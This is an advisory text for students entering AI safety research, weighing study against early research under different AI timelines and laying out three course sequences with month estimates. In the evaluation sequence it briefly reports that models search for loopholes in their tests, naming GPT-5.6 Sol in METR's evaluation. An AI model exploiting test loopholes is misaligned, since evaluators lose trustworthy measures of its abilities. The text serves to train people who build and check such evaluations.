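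Suppose two years of courses would double the useful research a student does each year, and at some date AI systems will make her research unnecessary. Whether she should take the courses depends on how far away that date is.

| Time until that date | Study first | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 × 2 = 16 | 10 |
| 3 years | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 9 | 6.5 |

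Studying first is better on average, even if there is a 50% chance that only three years remain. Starting research now becomes better if a year of research in the three-year case is worth more than six times as much as a year in the long case. Some people would accept that ratio, since research may matter most just before AI systems become very powerful.

The assumption that courses double her output matters at least as much, and nobody has measured their actual effect. If courses raised her output by only a quarter, two years of study would gain her nothing even with ten years left, because 8 × 1.25 = 10. The first few months of a subject probably help more than the later ones, so uncertainty about timelines favours short courses with research in between.

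### Three course sequences

The sequences below assume a student who knows school mathematics, including some calculus, and studies 15 hours a week. The times are rough estimates and will vary a great deal from person to person. Iliad schedules 6.5 hours of learning a day, which one of its organisers puts near the upper limit of concentration for most people. At that pace, five days a week, a 15-month sequence would take about seven months.

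**Agent theory, about 15 months**

| Step | What to study | Steps needed first | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proofs, sets, functions and induction | none | 1.5 |
| 2 | Computability, up to the recursion theorem | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Logic, up to both incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Probability, with a little information theory | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Decision theory and game theory | 4 | 2 |
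| 6 | Linear algebra and a short machine learning course | 4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | Continuity, compactness and fixed point theorems | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | One research paper, worked through line by line, and a small extension of it | 3, 5 | 2 |

The curriculum RAISE left online covers much of the first three steps. It requires two paid textbooks. It ends with Gödel's theorems, so the student has to study Löb's theorem separately. The roughly 30 exercises in *Fixed Points* suit step 7.

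She should start a small project after step 2, such as writing a program that prints itself and then two programs that read each other's code. The paper on FairBot is a good choice for step 8 because its main proof is short. She could design a new program and prove how it would play against FairBot and PrudentBot.

**Interpretability and learning theory, about 12 or 15 months**

| Step | What to study | Steps needed first | Months |
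|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python and linear algebra, side by side | none | 2.5 |
| 2 | Gradients, the chain rule and Jacobians | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | First project: build a probe on a small open model, then remove its direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Probability and information theory | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Deep learning, with programming assignments | 2, 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Statistics and some numerical methods | 4 | 1.5 |
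| 7, interpretability | Reproduce a published result and test it on another model | 5, 6 | 2 |
| 7, learning theory | Real analysis, the finite bound, VC dimension and the learning coefficient | 4, 5 | 5 |

The project comes early because it shows what the linear algebra is for. Students who enjoy asking why the probe works may prefer the theory branch, while those who want to try it on ten more models should probably choose interpretability. They can wait until step 7 to decide.

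**Evaluation and engineering, about 12 months**

| Step | What to study | Steps needed first | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python, version control and automated tests | none | 2 |
| 2 | First project: rerun a small published evaluation | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | The essentials of probability | none | 1 |
| 4 | Statistics and experimental design | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | The essentials of linear algebra and gradients | none | 1 |
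| 6 | Deep learning, including how developers train language models | 1, 3, 5 | 2 |
| 7 | Algorithms and basic computer security | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Design and run a new evaluation | 4, 6, 7 | 1.5 |

This sequence includes security because models look for loopholes in their tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's, and evaluators have to find those loopholes before the models do.

After step 4, the student should return to the evaluation from step 2 and recalculate its confidence interval. In step 8, an AI agent can do most of the programming, but she should read a sample of the transcripts herself to check that the score measures what she intended.
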